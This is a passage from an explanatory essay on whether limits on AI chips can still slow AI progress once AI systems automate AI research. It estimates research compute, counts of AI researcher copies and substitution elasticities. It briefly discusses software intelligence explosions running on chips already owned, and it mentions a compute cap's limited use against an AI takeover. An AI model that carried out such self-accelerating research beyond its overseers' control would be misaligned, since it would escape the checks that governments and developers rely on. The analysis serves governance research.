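# Compute as a governance lever when software drives AI progress

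## Why chips might still matter when software drives AI progress

Compute is computing power from AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI systems. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or money. It is one of the technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used in notable training runs had grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Chips improved far more slowly, with the number of operations a dollar could buy doubling every two years or a little longer, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

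Government policies that restrict, track or hand out chips to influence AI are called compute governance. The best-known example is the US controls on selling advanced chips to China. These policies assume that progress depends on chips, but progress also comes from better software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI companies' own models now write most of their new code. If AI systems take over the rest of the research too, a developer might keep improving its models for some time without new chips.

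In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. A pacing scheme has to act on something that officials can find and measure. Whether chips are still the right target depends on how much automated research needs them.

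### What a developer does with its chips

A developer divides its compute between serving customers and building new AI. The compute for building new AI, called research compute, has three uses. Developers use experiment compute for trial runs that test ideas but do not produce the released model. Research inference means running trained models, such as coding agents, to do research work. The final training run produces the released model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

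Suppose an engineer suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model learn faster. She trains two small models that differ only in the mix and compares their errors. A gain in a small model may vanish in a large one, so she repeats the comparison at several sizes and extrapolates with scaling laws, the fairly regular curves that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. If the idea still looks useful, her team tests it in a bigger trial with other promising ideas, because changes that help separately can interfere with each other. The company commits to a final training run only after that trial, and at the frontier the run can take three months or more. The company then trains the model further to shape its behaviour, tests it and releases it, and the model starts to use compute on customers' requests. At any stage, an AI agent might write the code,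 launch the trial or read the results in the engineer's place, and the compute used to run the agent then counts as research inference.

Handing over steps in this way is called the automation of AI research. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The change has been quick. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, already described AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work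 that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

### Why governments reach for chips

The standard argument for governing AI through chips comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen authors from universities, civil society and industry, several of them then at OpenAI. They rated the inputs to AI on four properties that make a thing governable. Compute scored high on all four, while data, algorithms and human talent scored high on none.

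Compute is detectable because frontier AI needs tens of thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, once Nvidia's leading chip, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and its site needs permits and a large power connection. Compute is also excludable, because a chip that one company is using is not available to another, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable too, since inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, whereas nobody has a comparable unit for the talent of a research team. Finally, the supply chain for compute is very concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography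 machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, so a government that wants to control supply has few firms to deal with.

These are properties of the chips more than of the work they do. A satellite can find a data centre, but, as the same paper acknowledges, it can't show which models run inside. Learning that takes monitoring or reports from the owner. This limit matters a good deal once the concern shifts from one enormous training run to daily research, because the same chip can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon.

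### How better software loosens the grip

Software progress means gains from better algorithms, data and methods, measured by how much less compute a given capability requires. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months.

By contrast, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its rule in operations, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about a sixth as many in a year and about a fortieth in two years. To keep covering models with that capability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold more than sixfold every year, and each cut would bring in more companies with smaller clusters. If automated research only doubled the pace, the yearly cut would be about fortyfold. Heim, Anderljung and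 colleagues acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the 2024 paper, that thresholds of this kind can go out of date fairly quickly.

Sastry and colleagues answer that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls, but the compute needed to be at the frontier rises, because developers use efficiency gains to build still better models. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable systems will come from a few companies with very large clusters, and governments can regulate those companies through their chips. This is a good answer for anyone concerned about the most advanced model, but it does much less for someone worried about a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, which stays dangerous even when it takes little compute. It also doesn't address the possibility that the frontier will move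 faster because AI systems are doing the research.

In a software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, and the improved AI does more or better research, with the chip stock held fixed. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether such a loop could keep accelerating. The loop would be faster than earlier growth because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. A control that only blocks the purchase of additional chips would come late, because the loop by definition runs on chips the developer already owns.

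### Why automated research still needs chips

The reply to this challenge has two parts. Both could be true, and they are worth keeping apart because they fail in different circumstances.

Research needs chips for experiments. Sastry and colleagues noted in a 2024 footnote that compute is arguably a driver of algorithmic progress itself, since it lets researchers try more designs, scale up the ones that work and notice effects that appear only at scale. An AI system might propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon. If each change needs a trial run to show whether it helps, and the chips can handle only ten trials a day, 990 proposals would still be waiting after the first day, and generating more would only lengthen the queue. Restricting chips would then restrict progress almost directly.

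The weak point in this argument is its assumption that software progress needs large amounts of compute for experiments. Researchers with better judgement can test only the most promising proposals, and in some situations AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which ideas will work. Researchers might also learn more from smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. The size of the bottleneck depends heavily on whether experiments must grow along with the frontier models they are meant to inform, and the available data do not settle this.

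The other part of the reply is that automated researchers run on chips too. Human researchers don't need chips to think, so a company that loses half its chips keeps all of its staff. The number of AI researcher copies, meaning instances of an AI system doing research work at the same time, equals the compute used for research inference divided by the compute each copy uses, so halving the chips halves the copies. Automation therefore moves research labour from an input that governments can hardly control to the one they control best, which on this view makes chip restrictions stronger.

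How much stronger is less clear, because the numbers are so large. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, if they take as much compute to run as today's systems, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. A developer that lost nine-tenths of its chips could still run hundreds of thousands of copies, so the loss would hurt only to the extent that the missing copies would have contributed. They might have duplicated each other's work or waited for the same experiments. Software progress also keeps lowering the compute that each copy uses. If the compute needed to run a copy fell as fast as the compute needed for training, the developer would regain its old number of copies about fifteen months after the cut, though it would still be behind where it would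 have been with all its chips.

Some things that slow automated research have little to do with the number of chips. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, a few tasks may remain hard to automate for years, and adding more research agents does not shorten a three-month training run. A slowdown from one of these causes is not evidence that a compute limit would work.

### Leverage

"Compute matters" is too vague to decide anything with. The useful quantity is leverage: the proportional slowdown of AI progress caused by a given proportional cut in compute. As a formula,

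leverage = (percentage fall in the pace of progress) ÷ (percentage cut in compute).

If a 10% cut in compute slows progress by 10%, leverage is 1. If the same cut slows progress by 2%, leverage is 0.2, and a regulator bears the full burden of the restriction for a fifth of the effect. For small cuts, leverage equals an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay fixed.

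For large cuts, leverage (the slowdown divided by the cut in compute) differs from elasticity. Suppose the pace of progress varies with the square root of compute, an elasticity of 0.5. Halving compute then slows progress by about 29%, so twelve months of progress would take about seventeen, and leverage is 0.29 ÷ 0.5, or roughly 0.6. A 90% cut slows progress by about 68%, and leverage rises to about 0.76. A leverage figure therefore needs to specify both the size of the cut and which compute is cut. A developer that loses a fifth of its chips can take them all from serving customers, which reduces its revenue but leaves its research unchanged.

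The historical record alone doesn't show how much leverage compute provides, because compute and research effort grew together and either could explain the gains. Companies have the same problem when they describe their own acceleration. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires capabilities progress to be twice as fast as before, and the speed-up to be plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

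Arguments about chip limits often conflate stopping AI progress, slowing it and changing who leads. A restriction may fail at one of these aims and succeed at another, so evidence about one does not carry over to the rest. Stopping progress is the hardest, because any chips left running allow some research. Sastry and colleagues noted that their idea for a government chip reserve would slow AI but not roll it back, since existing chips, algorithms and data would remain in use. Leverage is relevant to slowing progress, and a modest amount may be enough for some purposes. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that their proposed cap on research compute would delay progress by a year, though they doubt that a year would be enough by itself to prevent an AI takeover. Export controls that limit one country's laboratories can change who leads without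 slowing the frontier. If a cap binds every developer equally, it can slow the frontier and leave the ranking unchanged.

The order of steps in assessing a proposed limit matters because each step depends on the one before. The first is to work out where research compute goes and how many AI researchers it could run. The next is to estimate how far extra research effort can replace experiments, and whether better algorithms depend on larger training runs. An analyst can then test whether a feedback loop could sustain itself on fixed chips, and check the models against what laboratories report and what has happened to Chinese developers under export controls. The last steps are to calculate how much a cut of a given size would slow progress, and then to choose which use of compute to limit.

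## Account for research compute and the AI researchers it can run

No frontier developer publishes a breakdown of its research compute. Outsiders can estimate how much went to final training runs, because developers release the resulting models and often disclose enough details about them. Subtracting the estimated cost of those runs from a company's total spending on research compute leaves a single combined figure for everything else.

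Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimated how much of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to final training runs. It took the company's compute spending from press reports, then estimated what OpenAI would have paid to rent chips for the final run of each model it released between April 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI owned hardly any chips at the time, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used. Of roughly $5 billion in research compute, about $500 million, or 10%, went to final runs such as the one for GPT-4.5. Epoch counted derisking runs, the trial runs that prepare for a final run, in the other 90%.

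One company in one year might have been unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared twelve months of each company's spending with the models it released in a twelve-month window starting one quarter later, since a company pays for research before the model comes out. To convert the operations in a final run into dollars, they assumed that most training ran chips at 15–35% of their peak speed and that an hour on one chip cost $1.50 to $3.

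*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) directly measures the compute that a much smaller developer, the Allen Institute for AI, used to build Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or about 18%.

| Developer | What the figure covers | Research compute | Share in final training runs |
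|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Development of Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

The agreement is reassuring because the researchers used such different methods, but the differences between companies mean little. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a single model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's figure covers only the computing it bought from other companies, not its own hardware.

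Money and GPU-hours also aren't the same as operations. Chips sit idle more often during research because jobs fail, engineers debug, and experiments wait for one another. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar as final runs did, the 10% of OpenAI's spending that went to final runs would account for 18% of operations. A rule that counts operations would therefore give a different split between experiments and final runs than a rule that counts chips.

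### What counts as an experiment

The other 77–90% of spending is an upper limit on spending on experiment compute, because in Denain and Wu's figures it includes trial runs of every size, the generation of synthetic training data, and the training of models that the companies never released.

Morrison and colleagues' count of development compute for Olmo 3 includes searches for good training settings, comparisons of data mixtures, failed runs, and ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see what it contributed. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, where a model first learns from a large body of text, and more than 91% in each of the later post-training stages. The share was about half in an earlier study that focused on pretraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages. A developer that only pretrains has one major round of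 experiments, but Olmo 3 needed at least six because each added stage has its own settings and data to test.

These percentages exclude data generation. The team used 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with slower AMD chips, to generate training examples with existing models and discard questions that were too easy. Because the chips differ, the GPU-hours aren't directly comparable, but data generation used slightly more energy than all the final runs combined. Including it lowers development's share of the energy to about 68%, with final runs and data generation at roughly 16% each.

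Generating training data is hard to classify because the chips are running a trained model, which looks like inference, but the model is producing data for training rather than doing research. A training run can also include work that looks like inference. When developers train a model to reason, they have it attempt problems many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts took 87% of the energy in the last stages of training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. An inspector who could tell only that a chip was running a model couldn't rule out that it was helping to train a successor.

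A limit on final training runs leaves roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of research compute unrestricted, and most of that compute probably goes to experiments.

### Research inference

Most of the estimates above predate significant use of AI agents for research. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new model family, the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

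If coding agents' share of research compute grew a hundredfold from January to July, we still can't tell how large it became without knowing the starting share. A share of 0.01% in January would have grown to 1% by July, and a share of 0.2% would have grown to 20%. From the multiple alone, we can conclude only that the January share was at most 1%, since the July share can't exceed 100%.

OpenAI's other growth figures cannot be combined with its figure for the share of research chips to recover the missing level, because they measure different things. The company also reported in July that its internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), had grown about 22-fold over the six months, but that total may include use by sales and marketing staff. A separate OpenAI report put the median researcher's output in June at 56 times its level of the previous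 November, but that figure describes only a typical user.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates that outside developers pay. At the 90th percentile, it was more than $7,000. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, reproduced OpenAI's chart of the median, which stays near zero in February, reaches about $150 in June and climbs steeply from late July. The July announcement therefore came before usage roughly quadrupled, and even a share published then would soon have been out of date.

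The dollar figures allow a rough estimate of the share of research compute that agents use. If a tenth of the staff spend at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 per person per day. If the research organisation has 2,000 people who work 250 days a year, which is a guess, their agents use at least $470 million of inference a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, which is also a guess, agents use about 2% of research compute, or 6% if the true average is three times the minimum. API prices presumably include a profit, which would lower the share. A reasonable guess for August 2026 is therefore a few per cent, though the error could be large and the share is rising fast.

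*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs to research. It lists the split in spending between them among the biggest unknowns that company data could settle. A developer could report the split as a single percentage with little effort. Even if shared only with a regulator in confidence, that figure would be more useful than all the multiples published so far.

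### How many AI researchers the chips could run

What agents use today says little about what the chips could support. For that, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number an AI system generates while doing one day of a researcher's work. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day. For the second number they take a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote 5 × 10⁵ tokens, on average, in runs of up to eight hours. The result is

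10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way in the tokens per day of work, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

The number of chips affects this estimate only through the 10¹³ figure, so the number of researchers falls in proportion to the number of chips. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million researchers (200,000 to 20 million), and one with a hundredth could run 200,000 (20,000 to 2 million). Even the lowest figure, 20,000, is larger than the research staff of any frontier company.

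The 20 million are human-researcher equivalents, and fewer AI researcher copies would be running at one time. A copy can work 24 hours a day, compared with eight for a person, so at the benchmark's pace about 7 million copies would do the work of 20 million people.

OpenAI is far from that. In August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which would be about 6,000 agent-workdays a day for 2,000 staff. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, regardless of what it achieves.

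### What breaks the count

The token estimate is the least reliable number in the calculation because it comes from benchmark tasks, which have clear goals and short time limits, unlike real research. OpenAI's spending of at least $940 per person per day, spread over 3.1 agent-workdays, comes to at least about $300 per agent-workday. The benchmark figure of 5 × 10⁵ tokens would cost $15 at API prices with GPT‑5.6 Sol, the company's flagship in July. Actual use therefore costs at least twenty times as much as the benchmark figure suggests.

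Much of the difference probably comes from reading. An agent rereads its instructions, notes and code at every step, and the benchmark figure counts only what models write. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes an extreme case, in which an OpenAI engineer ran 100 coding agents for a month and used 603 billion tokens, or 200 million per agent per day. The average price was about $2 per million tokens, against $30 for the text that GPT‑5.6 Sol writes, so most of those tokens must have been cheap rereading. Some of OpenAI's researchers may also have been using a more expensive model than Sol. But if the twentyfold gap in price reflects a similar gap in compute, 20 million researchers become 1 million, below the bottom of the published range.

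Chan and colleagues also assume that an expert-level AI researcher will cost about as much to run as today's models. That may be right, but today's models already differ a good deal in cost. OpenAI charges five times as much per token for Sol as for Luna, the cheapest model in the same family. Developers can also get better answers by using more compute. The "ultra" setting of GPT‑5.6 runs four agents in parallel on each task by default, which alone would cut the number of AI researchers the same compute could run to about a quarter. A model good enough to replace a senior researcher could well be large and slow, and check its work many times.

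The 10¹³ tokens are OpenAI's whole capacity for running models, most of which presumably serves paying customers. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes demand as growing faster than capacity, so each AI researcher would cost the company sales unless it took chips away from experiments instead. OpenAI could accept the lost sales, and a limit on compute might push it to, but the count of 20 million assumes that it no longer serves anyone else.

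Efficiency gains have the opposite effect. The same engineers reported that rewriting low-level code, much of it done by GPT‑5.6 Sol itself, had cut the cost of serving models by 20%, enough to run a quarter more copies on the same chips. Gains over longer periods are much larger. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of that. Hardware can also improve in ways that a count of operations does not capture. According to a November data insight by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the arithmetic capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold.

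These corrections multiply, so the count is far less certain than the published range suggests. For a developer with OpenAI's chips, the 20 million researchers would shrink to 5,000 if a day of research work took twenty times the benchmark's compute, an expert-level model needed ten times as much compute to run, and research got a twentieth of the company's inference capacity. That is about as many researchers as a large laboratory might employ. A ninefold gain in efficiency would bring the number to 45,000 a year later. All of these assumptions are rough.

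### More copies and better copies

Counting researchers assumes that enough weak ones equal one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much research work an AI system does per unit of compute on the tasks it can handle, and it determines how many copies can run. Capability is the share of research tasks that the system can handle at all.

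In his model the tasks are complements, which means that a shortage in one holds back the whole. Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the number of AI researchers the chips can run (in human equivalents), α the share of tasks AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. As long as the chips can run enough AI researchers to cover the tasks open to them, research output is

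R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is below 1, adding AI researchers raises output only up to a ceiling of L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If σ is 0.61, which is Tadepalli's value, and AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about six times what the humans would produce alone.

The formula also shows how losing 90% of its AI researchers would affect a developer. The table starts from 10,000 AI researchers per human, roughly the ratio a developer would have with 20 million AI researchers and a human staff of 2,000.

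| Share of research tasks AI can do | Output with 10,000 AI researchers per human (humans alone = 1) | Output with 1,000 per human | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 | 5.8 | 1% |
| 90% | 315 | 207 | 34% |
| 99% | 7,800 | 960 | 88% |

When AI can do only half the work, cutting the number of AI copies by 90% barely reduces output, because the copies mostly sit idle until people finish their share. Once AI can do nearly everything, the same cut removes most of the output. A limit on copies therefore has more effect as automation advances, which helps a regulator worried mainly about the last stage but not one who wants to slow things down earlier.

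OpenAI's researchers are still some way from that stage. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Better copies can't fully replace more copies either. If an AI model could do every research task but the chips could run only ten copies of it, the developer would have gained ten researchers. Spreading a fixed stock of chips over more tasks leaves less compute for each one. Tadepalli's model covers only the thinking part of research, not the compute for experiments, so the large research-effort numbers in the table apply only if experiments never delay the research.

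### Why many copies do not add up in proportion

Research output here measures effort, and ten times the effort may not bring ten times the progress. Economists usually model the pace of discovery as proportional to R^λ, where R is research effort and λ is the parallelisation exponent. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is normally below 1. At λ = 0.5, ten times the effort gives about 3.2 times the pace.

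The evidence on λ for AI is poor. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is hard to believe for headcount alone. Growth in compute over the same period may have inflated the average, and the estimates count researchers by paper authorship, which can miss people in neighbouring fields.

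A constant exponent implies, oddly, that losing nine-tenths of the research effort cuts the pace of progress by the same percentage whether the developer started with a thousand researchers or a billion. If that were right, a compute limit would slow progress however many researchers the developer had, and the enormous counts above would be no reason to doubt it.

These formulas can't be right for very large amounts of labour. Chan and colleagues, citing Philip Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026), note that the formulas give infinite progress in finite time if labour is infinite, even though some problems have to be solved in order and hardware has a top speed. Economists have tested the formulas on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, which is a weak basis for predicting what millions of extra researchers would do.

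If a project takes one researcher 100 days, and 10 of those days of work have to happen in sequence, ten researchers could finish it in 19 days and ninety in 11. Ten thousand would need just over 10 days, and so would a million. Past a certain point, the only way to go faster is to shorten the sequence, by having each copy of the AI think faster or choose a better path. Faster thinking also takes more compute. In Steinberger's case, turning off the agents' fast mode would have cut the monthly bill from $1.3 million to about $300,000. A developer with plenty of copies but too few chips would presumably keep the speed and run fewer copies.

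### How tight a limit on copies would have to be

The effect of a compute limit depends on how far the number of AI researchers the chips can run exceeds the number the developer can use. Nobody has measured how many a developer can use, but it might be 100,000, for illustration, with extra researchers adding almost nothing. If the chips can run 20 million, a government would then have to remove 99.5% of the chips before research slowed for lack of AI researchers. If they can run 1 million, as OpenAI's spending suggests, it would have to remove 90%. If each AI researcher takes a hundred times the compute in the original calculation, the chips can run 200,000, and research would start to slow after half the chips were removed.

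A limit on copies therefore constrains a developer only if the limit is very tight or each AI researcher needs a lot of compute to run. The second condition is more likely early on, when the first models able to do expert research may use a great deal of compute for each day of work. Without further cuts to the developer's compute, that condition would not last long, because efficiency gains would soon allow many more copies to run on the same chips.

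## Estimate whether more research effort can replace experiments

Even a developer with more AI researchers than it can use has enough compute for only a limited number of experiments. How much a limit on experiment compute would slow the developer depends on how well the extra researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing better ones, designing smaller ones, or finding improvements that don't need testing.

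Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Both sides of the dispute use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

R = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

R is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. K, L and R all equal 1 today, so R = 2 means twice today's research effort. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. When ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and either input can largely replace the other. When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, R = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

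### The ceiling on the pace of progress

Suppose experiment compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2, 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 2 at ρ = −1.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, who co-wrote the Eth and Davidson report on software feedback loops, calculated these ceilings in Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He treats R as the pace of software progress, so a ceiling of 32 means that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software improve at most 32 times as fast as today.

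| σ | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none | none |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | none | none |

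The last column is included because equal weights are only a convenient assumption. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer minimizes its costs, each input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put compute's weight closer to two-thirds. At ρ = −0.2, that change alone lowers the ceiling from 32 to under 8.

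Duplicated work lowers the ceilings further. At λ = 0.5, a 32-fold rise in research effort gives less than a sixfold rise in pace.

By the same formula, automation could make experiment compute a very strong lever or a nearly useless one, depending on σ. With equal weights, a 10% cut in experiment compute slows progress by about 5% today. Once automation has increased labour a thousandfold, the same cut slows progress by about 8% at σ ≈ 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), almost 10% at σ ≈ 0.67 (ρ = −0.5), and less than 0.2% at σ = 2.58.

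### What four developers' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ for AI research. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Nobody can observe σ directly, so they inferred it from how the companies responded to prices. A company that wants research at the lowest cost will buy compute until the last dollar spent on chips adds as much as the last dollar spent on salaries. With w for the wage and r for the price of compute, that condition becomes

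ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + a constant.

The slope is σ. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using ten times as much compute per person, σ is 1. If they leave compute per person unchanged, σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu allowed each company its own constant, so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the slope.

In this baseline version σ came out at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But the baseline assumes that an operation of compute is as useful to research in 2024 as it was in 2014. Frontier models grew enormously in between, and a trial that was informative about the models of 2014 may reveal little about those of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated an alternative in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

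N = x · (research compute ÷ training compute).

Here x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small trials. If a trial at a thousandth of the frontier's size is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. With N in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

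The table gives both estimates for each sample and method. The first number in brackets is the standard error clustered by company. The second is a Monte Carlo error, which allows for uncertainty in the underlying data. Whitfill and Wu did not report a Monte Carlo error for the last row.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
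| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every case they tried, which is fair for near-frontier experiments but too generous for raw compute. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the raw-compute σ to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The estimate from 2020 onwards, the period most like the present, is less than one standard error above 1. The near-frontier result is also less extreme than it looks, because its 95% interval, using the Monte Carlo error, reaches about 0.72. With equal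 weights, that value would allow a ceiling of six times today's pace.

The data are rough. Whitfill and Wu had only company-wide headcounts, which don't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For compute prices, they used cloud rental rates and guessed which chips each company was using in each year. Their coarsest variable is research compute, which they set at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

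They also list problems with the method. Growth in training compute explains much of the variation, leaving little for prices to explain. Causation may also run the wrong way. If researchers become better at using compute, companies may bid up their wages and buy more chips per person, which would look like substitution in the regression. The model also assumes that all labour is equally good and that the CES formula holds. They don't think it is obvious which version is correct. Both called their own findings inconclusive a year later, when writing with Cunningham and others.

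### Why the choice of unit reverses the answer

Suppose that over several years compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and largest training run both grow 1,000-fold. Research compute per person has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is log 100 ÷ log 10, or 2.

If we count near-frontier experiments instead, each one takes 1,000 times as many operations as before at a tenth of the price per operation, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company runs the same number of experiments with ten times the staff, so experiments per person have fallen tenfold. σ is therefore log 10 ÷ log 100, or 0.5.

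Both calculations use the same purchases by the company, whose spending on research compute has grown ten times as much as its spending on salaries. If compute was getting cheaper, the company seems to have bought more of it because the price fell. But if experiments were getting more expensive, the company seems to have paid more because it couldn't do without them.

The near-frontier estimate assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes and only headcount can move the ratio of experiments to staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. The error matters only if it changes over time, because an error that stays the same every year is absorbed into the constant. It is therefore harmless that Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest final runs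 took only a tenth of research compute. But a tenfold drift in the ratio, which nobody has measured, would be enough to remove the whole disagreement between the two calculations. If research compute in the example had grown only 100-fold, the number of near-frontier experiments would have fallen tenfold, spending on compute would have grown exactly as fast as spending on salaries, and both calculations would give σ = 1.

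### The case that experiments will hold research back

As the easy ideas run out, each further gain is likely to need more experiments. On this view, AI researchers would soon make the best possible use of the experiments available to them, and progress would then slow unless they could run more.

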